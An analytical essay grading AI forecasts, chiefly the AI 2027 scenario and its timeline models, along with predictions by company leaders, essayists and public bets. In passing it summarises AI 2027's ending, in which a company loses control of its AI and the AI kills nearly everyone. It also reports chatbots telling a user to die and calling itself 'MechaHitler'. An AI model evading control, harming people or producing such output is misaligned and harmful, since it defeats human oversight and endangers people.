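Kokotajlo reviewed the story himself in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had foreseen that chatbots would lead to models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then to agents, though he said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His worst miss was the political forecast that AI propaganda would split the internet into territories, each with its own ideology and software. He now thinks he was probably just wrong about that. He had also expected new chip factories sooner, and thought companies would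 train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* is more enthusiastic about Kokotajlo's earlier scenario. "He got it all right," Alexander wrote, before listing exceptions such as the US chip controls, which Kokotajlo had predicted for 2024 but which came in 2022. Alexander had a reason to praise the earlier scenario, because he was introducing a new one that he had written with Kokotajlo.

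The 2021 post is still impressive, because the order in which the technology developed was far from obvious at the time. But it is one story by one person, and people remember it partly because it turned out well. Nobody seems to have collected similar stories from 2021 to compare it with, so it is hard to tell how well an informed reader of AI news could have done.

### The scenario of April 2025

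*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) used the same method but took far more work. Kokotajlo had since joined and left OpenAI. The other authors were Lifland, who led the all-time rankings of a forecasting tournament at the think tank RAND, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. The team ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how events might unfold, and got comments from more than 100 readers. They also published five research supplements, including forecasts of when AI would automate coding and how fast it would improve afterwards.

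The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In mid-2025, AI agents are impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. OpenBrain then concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. Its systems automate much of coding in early 2026 and become superhuman coders in March 2027. By the end of that year, they have improved one another until they are superintelligent, far better than the best humans at almost everything. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and humanity survives.

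*AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", but its authors did not expect every detail to come true. Lifland told Filan (2026), in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that they had tried to choose the most likely course for the big questions and then filled in many details they considered unlikely. He put the chance that AI would develop the particular goals they described at perhaps 10% or 20%. Even a scenario made only of likely details can be unlikely as a whole, because if ten independent events each have an 80% chance, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

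Kokotajlo told Collier that such stories complement ordinary forecasts rather than replace them. Writing down each step can reveal that a possibility makes more sense than it seemed to, or that its plot holes can't be fixed. This is a good reason to write a scenario but a weaker reason to believe one, since a skilled writer can make an unlikely sequence of events feel natural.

### A most likely year that readers took for a median

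2027 was the authors' mode, the year they thought most likely for superhuman AI to arrive, but their medians were later. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers concluded that the authors thought superhuman AI would probably arrive in 2027, although Alexander's introduction had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

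The difference caused real confusion at the end of 2025, when the team released a new model with later dates. Several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median and reported a much bigger change of mind than had taken place. Some also attributed the date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects both errors and gives the two men's earlier medians, some of them reconstructed from old comments:

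| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Between April 2025 and January 2026, then, Kokotajlo's median moved by two or three years and Lifland's by about four.

The authors are partly to blame for the misunderstanding. They put the year in the title, and they conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. They added a note about the mode to the top of the scenario on 22 November 2025, nearly eight months after publication, and later changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. Kokotajlo's median was also 2027 for most of the time he was writing, from when the team started its first draft in January 2024 until February 2025, when it moved to 2028.

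### titotal's critique of the timelines model

In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist who later also criticised LEAP's scenario question, examined the code behind the coding forecast. *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) objected more to the model's structure than to the authors' estimates.

The simpler of the model's two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which was 15 minutes in early 2025. The forecaster chooses how long the horizon must be before AI counts as a superhuman coder. Nikola Jurkovic, who built the model with Lifland, chose a month and a half of human work, and Lifland chose ten years. The model then calculates when the horizon will reach that length, adds a few months for the AI to become cheap, and shortens the wait to account for AI's help with the research.

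Both forecasters split most of their probability about evenly between two ways the horizon might grow. In one, it keeps doubling every 4.5 months. In the other, which they called superexponential, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This never exceeds 45 months, however large n gets. The horizon therefore becomes infinite in less than four years, regardless of its initial length or the length the forecaster requires. The table applies both kinds of growth to the two thresholds, counting a year of work as 2,000 hours and omitting the later adjustments.

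| Horizon required | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, but on the accelerating curve, using it delays the superhuman coder's predicted arrival by less than eight months. A Reddit user whom titotal cites changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival date was still 2035.

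An infinite horizon isn't absurd. The authors argue that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and no finite horizon would describe it then. titotal also accepted that a curve can be a reasonable approximation over a short period even if it fails later. But neither point supports the 10% figure, on which the date depends heavily. The original model treated that figure as certain, and the write-up didn't explain where it came from.

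titotal also found the arguments for accelerating growth weak. One was that companies had been releasing models sooner after training them. If so, the early models were older than their release dates suggest, and the true growth in ability was slower than it looked. Another was that going from one-month to two-month tasks should be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, because the internet has many more tutorials and worked examples for short jobs than for long ones. METR had measured faster growth since 2024, but that could have been a one-time gain from a new kind of training.

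Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 bounty for the mistakes and dropped the argument about release dates. They also admitted that a graph they had circulated did not show a typical run of their model. Lifland's 8 June update, released while titotal was finishing the article, already treated the 10% as uncertain. They did not concede the main point, replying that some important influences on AI progress have no good data yet and that leaving them out doesn't make a model more accurate. They considered their model the least bad one available. They still considered superhuman coders by the end of 2027 a serious possibility, with a probability of 25% to 40% in the updated model.

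In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Mowshowitz welcomed the substance of the critique but thought titotal sometimes demanded too close a fit to past data. That is a fair worry about any forecast of something new, but it doesn't justify the 10%. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another critic who had experimented with the code recalled setting the probability of the accelerating curve to about zero because it looked suspicious.

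Later data do not settle which curve is right. In May 2026 the record 80% horizon reached 3.1 hours, about 3.6 doublings above 15 minutes. The accelerating curve reaches that level 14 months after the start and steady doubling reaches it after 16, a difference far too small to detect with such wide error bars. The curves separate clearly only at much longer horizons, which METR already has trouble measuring.

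The critique changed the forecast. In July 2025, Lifland moved his median for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He had originally set his median for a superhuman coder at 2030, later than the model's estimate of December 2028, to allow for undiscovered mistakes, and the next version of the model showed that this was sensible.

### The December 2025 model

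On 30 December 2025 the team released a replacement, which the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes. It simulates three stages. AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers at "research taste", meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, and then improves itself without needing people. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved to December 2031. The old model had given January 2027 with accelerating growth and September 2028 with steady growth, so the change was between three and five years. The project broke down the larger figure:

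| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Smaller speed-up from AI before it fully automates coding | 2 years |
| New estimates for other settings, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The first change corrected two problems. The old model did not properly account for diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the years before AI could do all the coding.

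Only about 0.6 of the five years came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than expected. Most of the rest came from improvements to the model rather than changes in the world, as the authors acknowledged. The date forecast in April 2025 had therefore depended about as much on choices in a few hundred lines of code as on anything happening in AI. Readers impressed by the amount of supporting research had no easy way to notice this.

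Both authors adjusted the model's output. Lifland added about a year and a half to his median for full coding automation, mainly to account for undiscovered mistakes and possible shortages of training data. Kokotajlo's intuition was that automation was less than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model and widened his range in both directions. He wrote that he would expect advanced AI sooner if benchmark trends kept up their pace or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and later if revenue only doubled. He thought benchmark trends were more likely than not to slow within a year or two.

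### Grading 2025 by its pace

Most scenario writers never report how closely events have followed their scenarios. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each measurable prediction a pace-of-progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast. For example, the scenario has an AI company first reaching a $500 billion valuation in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so by a simple count of months its valuation moved at a third of the predicted pace.

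| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon | A central path from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| The same, against the graph published at the time | A steeper path, drawn in error | 0.66 times the predicted pace |
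| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The two rows for time horizons compare the same measurements with different versions of the prediction. AI progress was on schedule according to one version and a third too slow according to the other. The corrected path represents the authors' model better, but readers in April 2025 had seen the uncorrected one, and an outside grader might reasonably have held the authors to it.

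Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They got this figure by grouping the predictions into categories and combining the results for each category. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly as expected. If those seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have needed to average only 53% to produce a mean of 75%.

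There is a good argument for using categories, because the authors were fairly confident about how much computing power companies would buy and much less sure what abilities it would produce. Counting computing power seven times would have rewarded them for the easier part. They also chose the method that made their scenario look worse. Choosing it in April 2025 would have been better still, since a reader who preferred the individual median could have reported 84% from the same results.

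The multiplier can be turned into dates. From the scenario's publication in April 2025 to the start of 2027, when its AI begins to take over AI research, is 21 months. To the end of 2027, when it reaches superintelligence, is 33 months. At 65% of the pace, these become

21 / 0.65 = 32 months, or late 2027
33 / 0.65 = 51 months, or mid-2029

The choice of average moves both dates:

| Pace | AI begins to take over AI research | Superintelligence |
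|---|---|---|
| 100% | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 84% | May 2027 | July 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | Mid-2029 |

This division assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, which is doubtful. Companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff at the same rate forever, and when Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for that, the dates moved to mid-2028 and mid-2030. A more basic problem is that the scenario's later events depend on AI speeding up its own development. If that effect is weak, progress at 65% of the predicted pace in 2025 doesn't mean that superintelligence will arrive in 2029, or at all.

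### The qualitative grades

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged most of the descriptive predictions for 2025 to be on schedule. Agents that book trips and order food appeared but struggled to attract users, as predicted. Coding agents became more independent and sold well, although programmers didn't use them through workplace chat programs as much as the scenario had suggested. The clearest error was OpenBrain's lead of three to nine months over its rivals. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the real lead among American companies at two months at most.

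Some of these grades are generous, and others concern statements that were hardly predictions. The description of how companies train chatbots was already true in April 2025, as the authors pointed out. The scenario also predicted that there would be no more public incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as the one in which Google's chatbot told a user to die. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors left the grade open because a footnote to the scenario had excluded behaviour that users deliberately provoked, and users had provoked some of Grok's. Readers of the grading raised similar problems with the wording. One asked which company was supposed to be in the lead, and how often a company had to update its models for the updates to count as "frequent".

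### How much does AI speed up AI research?

The dramatic events in *AI 2027* all follow from how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, this multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026, so software progress is nearly twice as fast as it would be without AI's help.

In early 2026 the evidence on how much AI sped up coding was contradictory. In a randomised trial by METR, experienced programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI doubled their coding speed. These studies covered different tools and people, and staff at an AI company may overestimate how much its product helps them. Coding is also only part of research. If a team spent half its time coding and half waiting for experiments, doubling its coding speed would make the whole project only 1.33 times as fast.

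Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this prediction, the most important one in the scenario, as behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the scenario. Calculating a pace is strange when the starting point has been revised, and the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* says that pace suits this measure less well than the others, so this is the prediction they are least able to grade.

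### Three revisions in 2026

The team moved its dates later throughout 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The table gives medians for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 2 April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
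| 16 August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the April change. Measurements showed that new models had kept time horizons on their faster trend, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That may have been a good judgment, but it changed the assumed requirement, not the measured rate of progress. At a doubling time of four months, it alone brings the date forward by about six months.

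By August the authors trusted time horizons less, because nobody knew which horizon would be long enough. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* adds two other methods, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up coding. A simple version of the second assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coding twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for an automated coder.

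Kokotajlo was struck that, in the full model, all three methods gave him nearly the same date. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but he chose the inputs for all three, and the authors admitted that they might unconsciously have picked numbers that confirmed their views. Informed people also still disagreed widely. In the same update, Kokotajlo's 90th percentile for an automated coder was April 2030, and Lifland's was October 2070.

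The August regrading put reality at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65%. Part of the increase may come from changes to the list of predictions. The authors had removed the mid-2025 benchmark forecasts as out of date, including their large miss on SWE-bench Verified. They also removed some forecasts of computing power, on which they had mostly done well. Their biggest error was now on public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen. They felt that people were talking about AI much more, and wondered whether they had picked a bad measure. A reader replied that he trusted the survey more than the impressions of people who spend their time among others interested in AI. The scenario also predicted that China's government would merge the country's AI projects into one national effort in mid-2026, which had not happened.

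*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger change on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). That would put reality five months ahead of the scenario on the measure that had looked furthest behind in February.

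In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive. The authors now all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They defined this as AI good enough that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone had been the end of 2028. The authors also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

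They supported the new date with several calculations. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave the second half of 2027, and extending employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Among the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

METR's estimate was uncertain, however. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at 1.3 the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of only 1.2. The calculations also aren't independent checks, because most of them rely on the same reports about recent progress at one company. Other people moved their dates at the same time, but this adds little support, because many of the reactions collected in Mowshowitz (2026), *Quickly, There's No Time*, were responses to the same METR report. If METR is right, though, the August model was seriously wrong.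 A forecaster who gave 4% to something that happened would receive a logarithmic penalty of 3.2, compared with 0.69 for saying 50%. The authors looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

### Learning, or a forecast that can't fail

Good forecasters revise their forecasts often, as the superforecasters in Tetlock's tournaments did. Someone who kept a 2030 date through 2026 without reacting to the evidence would deserve less trust. The AI Futures Project has moved its dates in both directions, explained each change and kept the old numbers online. In December 2025 Kokotajlo said that continued fast growth on benchmarks would make him expect advanced AI sooner. Growth continued, and in April he changed his forecast as he had said he would. He had also predicted that a slowdown was more likely than not, and so far that prediction has been wrong.

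The opposing argument is that no result seems able to count against the scenario. If AI progresses at 65% of the predicted pace, the authors divide the timeline by 0.65 and keep the story. They haven't committed to a pace below which they would call the scenario wrong. They have dropped old predictions and corrected a graph after the fact. When discussing the August grades, one of them suggested that perhaps they should have left out public attention, since it doesn't affect how fast AI improves. Most of these choices are defensible individually, but together they give the authors many chances to find that events are roughly on track. Someone who has published medians of 2027, 2028 and 2030 within a three-year period can also point to a good one in a wide range of futures.

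The direction of the changes gives some evidence for deciding between these views. If a forecaster is using all the available evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way the next revision will go. Lifland's median for expert-level AI moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. Five coin flips would all land the same way about 6% of the time. This suggests that he was reacting too slowly to news about AI, though so few revisions are weak evidence. He then moved his median later twice, and earlier again in 2026, which looks more like responding to news as it came in.

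The fairest way to score such a record is to count every version of the forecast, weighted by how long it stood, as Metaculus does with its users' forecasts, so that nobody can choose the best version afterwards. Kokotajlo would then get credit for expecting advanced AI early, but would lose points for the months in which he moved away from a date that turned out to be right.

The November forecast will be easier to test than most, because 2027 ends soon. But since August the team's dates have assumed that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments followed that advice, nobody could tell whether the forecast was right.

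## Company leaders, essayists and public bets

The AI Futures Project publicly grades its own scenario, but company leaders rarely review the forecasts they made in speeches and interviews. Other people grade those forecasts instead, and they usually must first decide what the leader meant.

### Ninety per cent of the code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that "I think we'll be there in three to six months", referring to a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code". The Singju Post (2025) dates the talk to 11 March, and a press report dates it to a day earlier. On either date, the first prediction came due between June and September 2025.

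Amodei didn't say whose code he meant. He was answering a question about AI's effect on jobs, which suggests he meant all professional programming, but some graders have generously taken him to mean code at Anthropic. He also didn't say whether he was counting only finished code merged into a shared codebase or also the many scripts that programmers run once and throw away.

| Reading | Share written by AI, late 2025 | Share in spring 2026 |
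|---|---|---|
| Merged code across many companies | 22% | 52% |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | More than 80% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Probably closer to 90% than to 50% | 90% or more |

The first row comes from DX, which sells software for measuring programmers' productivity. DX (2025) used developers' own reports from 266 companies, and DX's *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) covered more than 500. These companies pay to measure productivity, so they may not be typical.

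The late-2025 figures for Anthropic are October estimates from *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They are based on public statements and private conversations with staff. Amodei had recently told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff checked that he meant all of the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams". Redwood Research thought those teams were a minority.

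Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) later cleared up part of the dispute. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. According to a footnote, its leaders' figure of 90% or more had included scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is cautious because Anthropic can't trace the origin of every line.

Measured by merged code, Amodei's prediction was wrong at his deadline under either reading, by a factor of about four across the industry and a little under two at Anthropic. Most graders agree, though some are more lenient than others. Fortune (2026) called the prediction largely true at Anthropic but not for code overall, although it misstated the window as six to nine months. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's own model, to grade the prediction, and it gave Amodei an F.

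Redwood Research also calculated how much the failed prediction should count against Amodei. It read "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, implying roughly a 65% chance of success within six. The post's author, who had expected the prediction to fail, claimed to have won a little over one "bit" from Amodei. One bit means having given twice as much probability to what happened. Amodei's implied chance of failure was about 35%, so even someone certain of failure would have won only about 1.5 bits.

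The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of how much work AI was taking over, which is what most people wanted to know. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% is still 1.6 times as much code as an engineer merged in 2024. So engineers could, in principle, have written as much code themselves as before while their share of the total fell.

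Amodei made a much bigger forecast in the same talk. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work a person can do. This is easier to check than most chief executives' forecasts because it gives a probability and a window, from March 2027 to March 2029. Anthropic's official forecast that month was bolder, with such systems arriving in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered that very unlikely. In 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two", a margin wide enough to cover almost any miss on a forecast due in two years.

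### Agents and radiologists

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that the year "may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, marks this as a miss. That grade is reasonable for most companies in 2025, but coding agents were selling well by the end of the year. The word "may" also makes the forecast hard to prove wrong, because someone who gave the event a 30% chance could have written the same sentence.

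In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, made the best-known failed prediction about AI and jobs. He said that "people should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, and there is still a shortage.

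This is good evidence against Hinton's advice. A medical student who followed it would have avoided a profession that needed more people. It is weaker evidence against his forecast, which was about who reads scans better. Hospitals could keep hiring radiologists even if a program read scans better, because reading scans is only part of the job and cheaper readings may lead doctors to order more scans. The grading rule is based on whether AI displaced radiologists, and Hinton's wording makes that interpretation natural, but a fair record would grade the advice and the forecast separately.

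### *Situational Awareness* after two years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The 165-page essay called artificial general intelligence by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and urged the United States to guard its AI companies' secrets. Two readers published scorecards in 2026, one in March and one around the second anniversary. The later one graded eight claims:

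| Claim | Grade in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Models outpace college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment accelerates towards a trillion dollars | On track, and ahead of schedule |
| Open models fade, and secret algorithms give US companies a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
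| The US government starts a formal AI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| AI rapidly improves itself between 2027 and 2029 | Too early |
| Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The table omits revenue, although it caused one of the two main arguments. The March scorecard called revenue Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, since he had sketched AI revenue reaching $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the most generous estimate was $60 billion. Commenters objected that being within a factor of two was rather good, and that mid-2026 was still months away. The scorecard's author agreed that the grade looked harsh and softened the wording. The later scorecard still put him behind, using spring figures of about $45 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

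Both scorecards judged the forecast before its date, though they could have waited, and those figures were soon out of date. Todd puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $100 billion in July 2026, within weeks of Aschenbrenner's date. But Aschenbrenner forecast $100 billion for a single big technology company, and Anthropic, the larger of the two, was at around $65 billion in September. His forecast was therefore roughly 50% too high for one company, though almost exactly right for the two combined.

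The argument over open models, which anyone can download and run, is harder to settle with newer figures. In the later scorecard, the grader put the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the leading private ones, at a fraction of the price, and concluded that open models had plainly not faded. A commenter replied that open models were far behind and that investors were obviously betting on private companies keeping their lead. The grader conceded that "open models will fade" and "private companies will keep a lead" are different claims, and that the second might still be true.

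The distinction matters because Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on the lead lasting. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, keeping the best models private gains time but doesn't deny anyone the technology. Some Chinese developers have probably trained their models on the outputs of American ones, which makes their research look less impressive but suggests a lead is hard to keep. The "wrong" grade seems fair for the essay's argument as a whole, but too strong for the narrow claim that the best models stay private.

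The grader stated in advance, as few others do, that this verdict will return to "open" if the gap exceeds about 18 months for two model generations in a row.

The claim about AI researchers has come closer to true since the summer. The grader left it open because nobody had shown AI doing research by itself from start to finish. Anthropic disputes that. In an experiment it published in April, Claude agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best achievable, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But humans had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. Since November the AI Futures Project has also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

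Both scorecards relied heavily on Claude to gather evidence and draft the grades, and the second author runs a website that promotes the scorecard. This doesn't make the grades wrong, but a verdict can look better researched than it is when an AI system repeats an out-of-date revenue figure.

### Ledgers and loud claims

The AI Forecast Ledger applies the same idea to many forecasters. Each entry has a target date, a grading rule and links to archived evidence, and two AI models check the verdict blind. The site keeps a history of its changes. It withdrew its verdict on Hinton a day after posting it and restored it a week later with better evidence.

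In August 2026 the site listed 12 forecasts. Five had settled, one as a hit and four as misses. The misses were Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's about code, Altman's about agents, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The 4 September issue of the AI Forecast Ledger gave the same five verdicts but listed 11 forecasts, so one open forecast was no longer listed.

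A success rate of 20% means very little when it is based on five results. If each prediction had had an even chance of coming true, one hit or none would still happen about 19% of the time. The bigger problem is selection. The site collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and a prediction is often loud because it is extreme. Suppose a hundred experts each guess a date, and the guesses fall evenly on both sides of the right one. If a list includes only the ten earliest guesses, all ten will miss, and readers will conclude that experts expect too much of AI.

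Timing adds to the distortion, because a bold claim about 2025 can be checked in 2025, while a sceptic's claim that human-level AI is ten years off can't count as a hit for ten years. The ledger includes such a claim from Yann LeCun, another deep-learning pioneer, which is still pending. On the LEAP panel, by contrast, timing made underestimates show up first.

Jessica Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* shows the same pattern in a larger sample. Taylor, who has collected and graded predictions for several years, reviewed 12 about 2025 and marked one correct, one partly correct and ten false or probably false. She notes a selection effect, since people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI. One of the ten was her own, but she had underestimated language models.

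Grading forecasts only as right or wrong also treats near misses the same as wild ones. One of Taylor's forecasters gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. Taylor correctly marked this false, but OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about nine months after the deadline. The median AI researcher had expected to wait until about 2054, so the forecaster's prediction was a far better guide for planning.

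Todd looked at how late predicted events happened, and his assessment of company leaders was much more favorable than the ledger's. He found that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that readers would have done well to expect anything promised in six months to take six to eighteen. This rule roughly fits Amodei's prediction if he meant Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged code passed 80% within 14 months, but not if he meant the whole industry, where AI's share was still about half after 15 months.

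Musk's predictions fit it less well. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human "probably around the end of next year". In 2025 he said digital superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On 31 August 2026 he said AI would be superhuman at everything digital by the end of 2027. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of today's AI, complained in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (2026) that Musk had moved the date without mentioning it. Marcus had offered to bet him $1 million both times and got no answer. Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI* that an investor offered to raise the first bet to $10 million.

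Sceptics' mistakes get less attention. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted that AI would soon equal world-class mathematicians. Todd reports that Marcus called this "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, so any track record that includes prominent dismissals would have to count this one as a miss for Marcus.

### Bets between named opponents

A bet leaves the grader less discretion because the two sides have to agree on the terms before they know the result, and each has a reason to close any loophole that would help the other. The odds also give some indication of how confident they are, unlike a prediction that something "may" happen.

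Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who have long disagreed about AI risk, made a bet in early 2022 for credit rather than money. They bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would reach gold-medal standard at the contest by 2025, under its time limits. Christiano put the chance below 8%, about the same as the experts in that year's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold.

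Yudkowsky won the bet, which is the only hit in the AI Forecast Ledger. But the ledger lists his forecast as "AI will win gold by 2025", when he had only committed to a probability above 16%. He may well have thought AI would probably not win. A list of hits and misses can't show that a forecaster thought an event unlikely but gave it a higher probability than his opponent did.

Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold at least twice as much probability as Christiano had, so the win is one bit of evidence in his favour. A reader who had thought the two men equally likely to be right about AI should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. If no AI had won gold, the ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, which is almost no evidence. Yudkowsky would need seven such results, on unrelated questions, to reach odds of more than 100 to 1.

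Two-to-one odds overstate how much the bet's result shows about whose worldview is right. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expects more abrupt jumps and thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone. The medal showed that mathematical ability arrived sooner than Christiano thought likely, but a smooth trend that was steeper than he expected could have produced the same result. The bet also did not test whether AI will have dangerous goals.

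In January 2023, after ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of them by the end of January 2029. His opponent was Matthew Barnett, who also wrote Metaculus's question about the first general AI. That March, GPT-4 got an A on a newer exam. The bet requires five A's, so this didn't settle it, but Caplan had allowed six years for something that began to happen within three months. He misjudged the speed of progress, which is little evidence about his other doubts, such as those about how much AI will change the economy.

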